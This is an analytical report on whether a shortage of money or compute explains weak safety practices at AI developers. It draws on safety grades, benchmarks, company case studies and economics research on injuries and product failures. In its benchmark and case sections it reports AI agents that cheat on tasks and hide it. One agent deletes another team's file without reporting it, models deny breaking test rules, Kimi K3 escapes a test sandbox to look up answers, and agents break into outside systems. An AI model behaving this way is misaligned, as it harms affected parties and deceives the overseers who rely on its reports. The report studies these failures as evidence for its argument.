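Smaller developers skipped the cheap work almost as consistently as the expensive work. The grades for each area show the same pattern when converted to points. In risk assessment, which includes the most expensive testing, the four larger developers lead the three smaller ones by an average of 2.05 points. They lead by 2.0 in governance, where much of the work is writing policies and following them, and by 1.9 in safety frameworks. If a shortage of money were the main obstacle, the lead in risk assessment should be clearly larger than the other two.

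One objection is that a safety framework costs more than the few months a few people spend writing it, because it usually commits the company to much more expensive tests and safeguards. A developer that can't afford the tests has good reason not to promise them. This applies less to a whistleblowing policy, which creates few later costs. No smaller developer has published one. Google DeepMind and Meta haven't either, although both gave details in the survey or published related policies.

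A second problem is that grades can't fall below F. All three smaller developers received an F in both risk assessment and governance, so even if the main cause were managers who don't care about safety, a shortage of money could also be limiting their testing without lowering their grades. The comparison therefore gives some evidence against money as the main reason for weak practices, but it couldn't show whether a shortage of money adds to other causes.

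### How the models behave

Testing the models themselves avoids some of the problems with grading documents, because it measures results whether or not a company describes how it achieved them.

Smaller developers can match larger ones on simple refusals. AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark in the index, tests how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies, using 5,694 prompts. Z.ai's model scored 0.94 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's at 0.93 and well ahead of Anthropic's and Alibaba's at 0.86. Mistral's scored 0.40. Z.ai's score may partly reflect too much caution, because its model did badly on another test of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Still, smaller developers seem able to afford to train a model to refuse requests that clearly break the rules.

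Resisting a determined attacker is harder. In a test of AI agents under attack, scored from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), OpenAI's model scored 41.5, Anthropic's 44.5, Google's 68 and Z.ai's 75.8. xAI's scored 90.1, about the same as DeepSeek's and Mistral's. The order is roughly what one would expect if strong defences take a lot of money, except that xAI, which had the money, did about as badly as companies that lacked it.

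In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers newer models. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a high score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

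The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, for some of the 20 models tested. The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
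| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. Models from Google and xAI had the two highest, and the rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8 to almost 63 percent. A company's budget doesn't determine how often its models cheat, since Google's results vary so much. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Z.ai, the Chinese developer Moonshot and the chipmaker Nvidia were also among the worst. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so the developers in this group don't all lack money.

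Cheating rates are relevant to safety because cheating may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But low cheating rates also make a better product, because customers don't want an agent that deletes other people's files. OpenAI may have put a lot of work into reducing cheating for commercial reasons, and a benchmark can't separate the effects of that work from the effects of safety spending.

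Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models in open competitions. In November 2026, attackers broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts, the lowest rate among 24 models. The highest rate, 11.4 percent, was for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from Nvidia, again a company that could easily have paid for more testing. If each attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 3 percent chance of breaking through the OpenAI model's safeguards and a 70 percent chance with the Nvidia model.

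The best developers' models still cheat in some settings. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government study broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute, which ran the study, counted any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the permitted scope. It treats the results as minimum estimates because the separate model it used to look for such actions may have missed some.

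### Other differences between large and small developers

The three smaller developers in the index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, let anyone download their best models, while the other six companies keep theirs private, so every comparison between small and large developers in the index also compares open models with closed ones. Openness affects the grades directly because reviewers considered whether users could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, and none of the three has protection against that. Openness also gives a developer less reason to pay for a large monitoring team.

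The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and most of the others rely on public documents, so a small developer could run good tests in private and still receive an F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just doesn't publish what it does. The index leaves out spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely reveal it.

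The survey let companies fill these gaps. OpenAI, for example, described how long outside testers had access to its models and on what terms. The four companies that didn't answer hold the bottom four places. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or it may be another sign that they give safety little attention. Answering 35 questions takes staff time, which is scarcer at a small company, but Z.ai answered even though it has far less money than xAI, which did not.

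National rules also affect companies' safety practices. China has no binding national rules on the most extreme risks from advanced AI, but it requires developers to assess the security of their services before release and to label AI-generated content. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud must all label text generated by their models. The institute found no comparable labelling of text at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. Chinese developers may therefore spend money on legally required work that adds little to their scores in an index focused on other risks.

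Laws in California, New York and Illinois place extra duties on large developers. The five companies with published safety frameworks are all American, and several updated theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Larger developers may therefore have better safety practices partly because they face stricter laws, and not only because they have more money.

The choice of companies also limits the comparison. The institute looked mainly for developers with highly ranked models, though it also wanted each major region represented and kept DeepSeek after its models had fallen out of the top ten. A small company that spent heavily on safety and ended up with a weaker model would probably not qualify. The smaller developers in the index may therefore have spent an unusually large share of their money on making their models stronger. MiniMax isn't in the index, which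 leaves Z.ai as the only smaller developer with both a grade and detailed public accounts, so there is no way to check whether grades at such companies rise when compute takes less of their money.

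## What single developers did when money or compute was short

Individual decisions show what a company gave up and the reasons it gave, which grades and accounts leave out. One well-documented case can prove that a compute shortage takes resources from safety work somewhere, or that a small company can protect that work. Cases can't show how often either happens, because companies publicise decisions that make them look good, and employees who quit in protest talk about the ones that made them leave. If a manager quietly drops a test to save money, outsiders probably never hear about it.

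### Mistral before and after its €3 billion

Mistral's case is the closest to a natural experiment, because the company received a large sum on a known date. If a lack of cash had been limiting its safety work, that work should have grown afterwards.

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by Samsung Electronics that valued the company at more than €21 billion. Its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists research, computing capacity, infrastructure and commercial growth as uses for the money, and doesn't mention safety. Funding announcements are advertisements, so the omission is only weak evidence of how Mistral will spend the money. But a safety programme costing $20 million a year would use less than 1 percent of the sum each year.

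Mistral's safety record before the round was poor. Euronews (2025) reported in May that outside red-teamers had found two Mistral models that read images 18 to 40 times more likely than rival models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The larger model was also 60 times more likely than models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce material that sexually exploits children. Mistral also disclosed little about its methods. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which graded the company's disclosures in December 2025, gave it no points for explaining how it acquires training data, which would have cost it very little. Mistral did some safety work before the money came. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a small open-weight model, released in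 August, that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

The company published more about safety when it released Mistral Large 4, its largest model. On 6 October Mistral opened a preview on its own servers but held back the weights until 29 October. Mistral said that in the meantime security companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. When it released the weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests on three public benchmarks, up from about 95 percent for the preview. In its own measurements, this was the highest rate among open models, compared with 51 percent for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

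Holding back the weights matters more than the refusal score, because the delay gave testers a chance to find faults while Mistral could still fix them. Mistral probably gave up little by waiting, since it spent the same three weeks on further reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on a coding test from 28 to 41 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders can't judge how hard they tried to break the model.

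The refusal score is also limited because it covers only hacking and its prompts are public, so any developer can prepare for them. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 refused 94 percent in Mistral's comparison. Yet in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, Park (2026) reported that a joint British and American evaluation had found no safeguards in Kimi K3 against offensive use. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can retrain Mistral's model to stop refusing, which the benchmarks don't measure. According to Maier, Mistral said it had seen some misuse for hacking in live traffic and was adjusting its safeguards.

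Mistral's published testing improved after the funding round, but the money is unlikely to be the reason. The company previewed Large 4 within weeks of the round, and training a model with a trillion parameters normally takes months, so it must have made most of the decisions about the model earlier. Mistral's next model will be a better test of the money's effect, because the company can plan it with the new funding.

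Large 4 also shows that Mistral had some room in its budget. The company trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Its vice president of science described the cluster as "a fraction of what all the competitors use" in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). If all those chips were used for the three extra weeks of training, the computing was worth about $5.7 million at $3 per chip-hour, roughly the fixed cost of a serious testing programme. The real figure may be lower, since the same chips also served the preview. Still, a company that can train a model for three more weeks in response to customer feedback can probably afford more tests.

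Mistral has a business reason to want its models to refuse fewer requests. It sells Large 4 to companies that defend their own software, which often involves proving that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Several leading closed models score near zero on a test of this work because they refuse to do it. Nolan gives an example that supports Mistral's case. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models for help, were repeatedly refused, and switched to an open model from Z.ai. A developer with these customers might restrict its models less than Anthropic does even if compute were free.

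Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, hasn't blamed costs either. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the American debate about AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" in a CNBC interview in September. He argued that agents with many tools do unexpected things and that companies need systems to contain them. He added that Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for their agents.

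The known accidents support part of this charge. They include OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and three tests, described by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet and got into other organisations' real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the richest developers in the world, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failures. But outsiders know about Anthropic's cases because Anthropic described them, so the lack of similar reports from Mistral is only weak evidence that Mistral takes more care. OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the interview because the model fell short of its safety standards. That decision must have been expensive, which makes it hard to dismiss OpenAI's concern as a cover.

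Mensch told CNBC that Mistral had been raising capital for the compute to train bigger and more powerful models, and that he expected the next generation to narrow the American lead considerably. This fits the theory that developers put new money into matching their rivals' compute.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot made a different choice about the same kind of ability. The company had money. According to Chinese press reports, it raised $500 million at the end of 2025, and its founder told staff that it held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash. Chips were harder to get because of American export controls, and in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips.

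That month, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in June. Moonshot then used much more compute for further training, which produced Kimi K3.1 Pro. On its Kimi blog, the company describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once.

The model's hacking ability rose along with its other abilities, though Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it. Moonshot's explanation, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, is that security material was mixed into the general data for mid-training (a stage between the first pass over large amounts of text and the final training) and that the reinforcement learning tasks included security exercises. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

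Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which gives a model a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program through a recently disclosed flaw. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
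| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised Kimi K3's score by 57.2 points, but removing the data cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. A determined attacker could make up much of the loss by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need five attempts to match three by the version trained with the data. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would stay out of reach however often the attacker tried. Removing the data clearly made the model somewhat worse at hacking, but the model is still not bad at it.

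Removing data is cheap, since finding the relevant material takes some staff time and a modest amount of computing. The comparison may have cost more, because Moonshot needed a second version of the model trained on the full data. If it repeated all of the later training to get one, the chips for that would have cost as much as those for the released model's own later training. It may instead have reused an earlier version, which would have cost almost nothing.

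The larger sacrifice was in the model's capabilities. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test instead of finishing behind it. Moonshot gave up that lead in the same month that Mistral was advertising Large 4 for its security skills. The cuts don't seem to have hurt the model's other work. On a demanding test of coding agents, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 percent for the released model, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

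Moonshot said publicly that it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that it also argued that the model trailed closed models that had been on sale for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights came out as planned in early November. Outsiders can now test the released version, but they can't repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot kept.

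Political pressure is another plausible motive. Moonshot already faced the White House's accusation and the findings about Kimi K3's hacking ability. In August, Kimi K3 drew more criticism when it escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) also reports that, only a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws. Moonshot had to remove the data before training, so it must have done so well before the proposal. The draft rules can therefore explain the decision only if the company expected them.

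Moonshot had limited access to chips but, whatever its motive, used some of them to produce a model that was deliberately worse at something customers want. High computing costs didn't prevent that, but they may have influenced which safety measure Moonshot chose, since removing data is much cheaper than a human trial or a round-the-clock monitoring team.

### DeepSeek's low training costs and late safety tests

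DeepSeek became famous for how little it spent on training. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it said training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. In a September 2025 *Nature* article, it put the cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 at a further $294,000.

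These sums are only a small part of DeepSeek's budget, so comparing a $5 million safety programme with them alone exaggerates its relative size. The company also had a rich parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek was therefore short of compute at the time but, by his account, not of money.

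DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with very little information about its safety. Researchers at Cisco promptly tried 50 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, and the model complied with every one. They said the test cost less than $50. DeepSeek could easily have afforded to run it before release, and would have learned that R1's refusals were easy to bypass.

DeepSeek published a fuller evaluation eight months later, with the *Nature* article. It compared R1 with other companies' models on public safety benchmarks and a test of its own, and judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It rated R1's safety much higher when a separate filter checked conversations. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that filter unless they add one.

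Peer review helps to explain why this information appeared when it did. According to *Nature*, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek had published little on the subject, but it wanted the paper in the journal, so the reviewers could get it to disclose more without providing money or chips.

DeepSeek hasn't said why it waited, and it may have done more testing in private, particularly of the political content that Chinese regulators care about. A shortage of chips could have limited how many large tests it ran, but it can't explain why DeepSeek skipped or didn't disclose tests that cost very little. Nor can it explain why the company still reported no tests for dangerous capabilities in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, when other developers had already published plenty of examples to copy.

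### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a safety team can run short of compute inside a rich company. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years.

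In November 2023, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. It was short of chips because ChatGPT had grown faster than expected. It wasn't short of money, since Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in the company earlier that year.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that Superalignment never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders had left that month, and one of them, Leike, wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other teams. Of the five developers discussed here, OpenAI is the only one where a senior insider publicly complained that a lack of compute was holding back safety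 research.

The promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Compute bought later didn't count, and *Fortune*'s sources said nobody had settled how to spread the team's share over the four years. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units, enough for 25 a year, and that its total compute then tripled every year. The team would be due 20 units. The table compares providing those units evenly with leaving most of them until the end. The figures are invented.

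| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Paid evenly | Paid mostly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 1 (4%) |
| 2 | 75 | 5 (6.7%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| 3 | 225 | 5 (2.2%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 4 | 675 | 5 (0.7%) | 17 (2.5%) |

Both schedules satisfy the literal terms of the pledge. Under the second, OpenAI could have given the team 4 percent in the first year and still been on schedule when it closed the group after ten months. A pledge like this needs a yearly minimum and someone outside the company who can check it.

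The group did get some resources. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a small, old model supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. So the team had some access to the company's best model at the time, though less than it wanted. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers that month.

The chips went elsewhere because serving waiting customers brought in revenue immediately, while the benefits of research on superhuman AI were distant. Cheaper or more plentiful chips might have helped a little by shortening the queue of customers. Internal politics may also have played a part. Sutskever joined the board members who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, which left Sutskever in a poor position to argue for more chips.

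Events since then suggest that OpenAI can find compute for safety when it sees an urgent reason to. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it accepted that monitoring its own agents would use a lot of compute. It had much more money by 2026, but it was also responding to a public accident, whereas Superalignment had worked on a danger that hadn't yet arrived.

### Anthropic when it was small

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. The company raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It needed a lot of compute from the beginning. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on its next model, according to an investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023.

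Anthropic hasn't published a safety budget for those years, but its papers describe some of the work. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the company hired several hundred online workers, who made 38,961 attempts to get its models to say something harmful. It released the attempts for other developers to use. If each attempt took 15 minutes and the workers earned $20 an hour, their pay would have been about $195,000, or 0.03 percent of the $704 million the company had raised. The company also put research staff and compute into the project, testing models of three sizes with different kinds of safety training.

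In 2023, Anthropic described a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. At $200 an hour, 150 hours of their time would have cost $30,000. A company that could train its own models could easily have afforded the project, but few developers of any size had done anything similar by then.

The most costly decision may have been Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. The company finished training the first version in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, saying it wanted more safety testing and didn't want to set off a race. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became the market leader. A small company with few products might have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips to serve the public, so safety may not explain the whole delay.

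The founders' beliefs explain much of this. They had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they hired people and found early investors who shared their concerns. They also believed that researchers could study the most serious dangers only on large, capable models, so in their view much of the spending on compute also served safety. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to build large models, and an outsider can't separate the two purposes. But the company would not have done the red-teaming or published the attacks if all its spare money had gone to compute.

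Anthropic's early finances were also unusual. Hardly any startup raises $704 million before it has a product, and investors who cared about safety were less likely to object to spending on it. Anthropic had no customers in 2022, so its researchers didn't have to compete with them for chips, whereas Superalignment had to compete with millions of ChatGPT users. Years later, when Anthropic had far more money, many customers and rivals close behind, it weakened its pledge to pause development.

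## What studies of other industries found

Airlines, mines and factories have accident records going back many years, and many of their owners publish financial accounts. Economists have used both to test whether a company becomes less safe when it runs short of money. Their studies are relevant to two of the conditions for a squeeze: the company cannot raise all the money it needs, and it is willing to cut safety when cash is tight.

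### Cash and workplace injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) linked injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. About 7,900 of the workplaces appeared in more than one year, so Cohn and Wardlaw could compare each of these with itself over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between workplaces, such as how dangerous their work is.

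Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the next year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept someone off work. Current injuries had no link with debt taken on in later years, which counts against the idea that injuries cause the debt. But cash and cash flow, which more directly measure how much money a company has available, had no clear link with injuries when the study compared each workplace with itself over time. Bad management could also cause both debt and injuries.

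Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007, credit markets froze, and companies with a lot of debt falling due struggled to refinance it. Oil prices swung widely, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. The table compares workplaces affected by each event with similar unaffected ones, and gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow.

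| Event | Change in cash | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | More for companies with foreign profits | 8.7% lower | Not statistically significant in some versions of the test |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Less for companies with debt falling due | 11.9% higher | Injury trends in the two groups already differed |
| Oil prices, 2002–09 | More for oil producers' other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% lower | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

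These percentages are larger than the change that occurred, because they are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which equals 14.6 percent of a company's assets. Companies that could use the tax holiday had foreign profits averaging only about 4 percent of assets, and their injury rate fell by about 2.4 percent. The larger percentages rest on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the cash.

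Still, all three tests gave consistent results, and one hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all because different companies were exposed to each event. The tax and oil effects were stronger at companies with more debt, as one would expect if a shortage of money had limited safety work. Cohn and Wardlaw had to infer that work from injuries because most companies, like AI developers, don't publish or even track what they spend on safety.

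An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found instead that companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point to its small sample and add that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its published policies while giving testers less time with each model.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports the link with debt. It finds that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gives creditors more control, and attributes the decline to creditors' pressure to cut costs. But companies that break loan terms are often already in financial trouble, so the creditors' influence is hard to separate from the effects of that trouble.

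But injuries can fall even when a company takes on more debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) covers 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, relative to workplaces of similar size in the same industry. The fall was smaller where the buyout left the company with more debt, so debt may have done some harm that other changes outweighed. Among these changes, executives mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. Buyers may also have picked companies that were about to improve anyway.

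Injuries fell most at companies that had shown signs of pressure for quick results, such as close attention from stock analysts. MiniMax and Z.ai moved in the opposite direction, from private to public ownership, when they listed their shares. If short-term pressure discourages safety work, a listing could weaken a developer's safety programme even though it raises the money to pay for one.

### Why a boom can make a company less safe

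If money were all that mattered, companies should be safest when business is good. Yet injury rates across the economy tend to rise in booms. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain this with a model of a mine that chooses its output, q, and its safety equipment, E, to maximise

pq − κA − RE

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ is what each accident costs the mine, and R is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. A higher metal price strengthens the mine's finances, which lowers R, so the mine buys more equipment. But a higher price also makes lost production more expensive, so the mine digs faster and spends less time on training. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

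Charles and colleagues measured both effects at American mines, using world prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2016, which no single mine can influence much. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 10 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 percent in the next quarter, and inspectors found about 1.3 percent more violations. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, rose too. Injuries also rose among experienced workers, so new recruits accounted for only part of the increase.

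To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals. When silver is expensive, a company that mines both gold and silver has more cash but no extra reason to speed up work at its gold mine. A 10 percent rise in the price of the other metals cut injuries by about 0.2 percent, while the same rise in the price of the mine's own metal increased them by about 1.2 percent. The prices of randomly chosen metals that the owner didn't produce had no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. Nobody knows how much of the extra cash reached each mine, so the two figures don't compare equal sums of money.

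For an AI developer, money from investors is like cash from a sister mine, and a surge in customers is like a rise in the price of the mine's own metal. Cheaper compute has both effects, because it leaves the company with more cash and makes each additional training run better value. A discount on compute would therefore probably increase safety work less than a cash grant of the same value.

### Profits and airline accidents

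Airlines are a closer parallel to AI developers than mines are, because airline accidents harm customers as well as staff. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is the share of sales left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can reduce profits. The study also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

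In Rose's study of airlines, a rise of 7.6 percentage points in profit margin (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which counts against the idea that good managers produce both profits and safety. Evans later studied 105 airlines and got a nearly identical estimate.

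Rose then divided the airlines by size. The table shows the change associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the margin, as a range across several versions of the analysis. Incidents are dangerous events that cause no serious injury or major damage. The incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0–2.8% fewer | 4–8% fewer |
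| Medium | 0.4–1.8% fewer | 1.9–2.7% fewer |
| Large | Between 0.7% fewer and 0.2% more | 0.7–1.4% more |

The pattern fits the idea that smaller companies have more trouble paying for safety. However, the differences between the groups in accidents could be due to chance. The differences in incidents are too large for that, but incident reports are less reliable because airlines can fail to file them. Airlines reported almost no incidents on international flights, for example, which is hard to believe. Underreporting by struggling small airlines can't easily explain the result, because it would make the link with profits look weaker than it is. Rose left out commuter airlines, so the "small" airlines were small only relative to the others in the study.

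Rose can't tell whether less profitable airlines lacked the money for safety or, as in Shavell's explanation for carelessness, had less to lose from a crash. Reputation could also matter, because an airline that may not survive has less reason to protect its name. A government subsidy for safety would help with a lack of money much more than with the other two problems.

By contrast, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. This suggests that managers economise on safety when they are close to a target and a small saving could help them reach it. If a shortage of money were the main cause of accidents,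 the airlines in the worst financial shape should have had the most. However, the analysis relies on past performance to identify each airline's target, and that may be a poor guide to what managers were aiming for.

### Debt and faulty products

Research on product recalls covers harm outside the company. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that American companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. To test whether debt was the cause, they looked at two events that cut cash across whole industries. They also found more recalls among companies with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began, much as Cohn and Wardlaw did for injuries. A recall happens only after someone finds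 a fault and the company acts on it, so a company that hides its faults looks safe in these data.

The link may depend on the country. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* (Yang, Li and Wu, 2023) also found that American manufacturers with more debt had more product failures, but in China those with more debt had fewer. Yang and colleagues argue that Chinese lenders have more trouble enforcing their claims, so companies there can keep investing when deep in debt. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how product faults come to light, so comparing them can't prove that explanation. The different findings still make it risky to apply American results to Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax.

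Companies may also cut quality that customers can easily see. *Running on Empty*, a study of American supermarkets, found that those with heavy debts ran out of goods more often, apparently because they were saving cash for debt payments. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once, but hardly any customer would notice if an AI developer dropped a test for biological weapons knowledge.

### Compliance costs and company size

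A large American study found that the burden of following regulations was heaviest for mid-sized companies, even though fixed costs should weigh most heavily on the smallest. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used a government survey of jobs and wages covering about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They judged which of 19,636 work tasks involved following regulations, then calculated how much of each company's wage bill paid for those tasks. That share averaged 1.34 percent on their narrowest definition and 3.33 percent on the broadest, which includes tax work.

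The share of wages spent on compliance peaked at companies with about 500 employees, where it was 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1 percent, those in the middle would spend about 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent. Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared companies within one industry and when they followed single companies as they grew or shrank.

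The peak seems to have two causes. Many rules exempt small companies or treat them more lightly, so the burden grows as a company passes each threshold. Beyond about 500 employees, companies can divide the work better by giving it to full-time specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that more lenient enforcement explains the lower burden on small companies.

Some AI developers may be close to this peak. Assuming each employee costs $150,000, the staff costs in their accounts would pay for about 430 people at MiniMax and 960 at Z.ai. But wages made up only 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 23 percent of Z.ai's, so spending 1.5 percent of wages on compliance would use only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of either company's budget. The study also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and auditors, the one-time cost of learning new rules, and profits lost through delay. These omissions matter more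 for AI because an outside audit is one of the largest costs in a basic testing programme. The study is therefore more useful for showing how the burden varies with company size than for estimating how large it is. A developer that has just outgrown an exemption may carry a heavier burden, relative to its size, than either a tiny startup or Google.

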